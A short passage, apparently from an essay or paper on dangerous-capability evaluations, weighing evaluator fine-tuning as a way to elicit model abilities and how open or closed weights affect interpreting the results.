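The fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues propose may be more useful here than secrecy. An evaluator that trains the model on related tasks before the test doesn't depend entirely on the developer to elicit its abilities, and the training may draw out abilities that would otherwise stay hidden. But it might also teach the model new ones, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can blur the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts. If the model's weights are public, the evaluator should count both, since an attacker could fine-tune it too. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the result may overstate the danger, and the evaluator would first need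 the developer's permission to train it.
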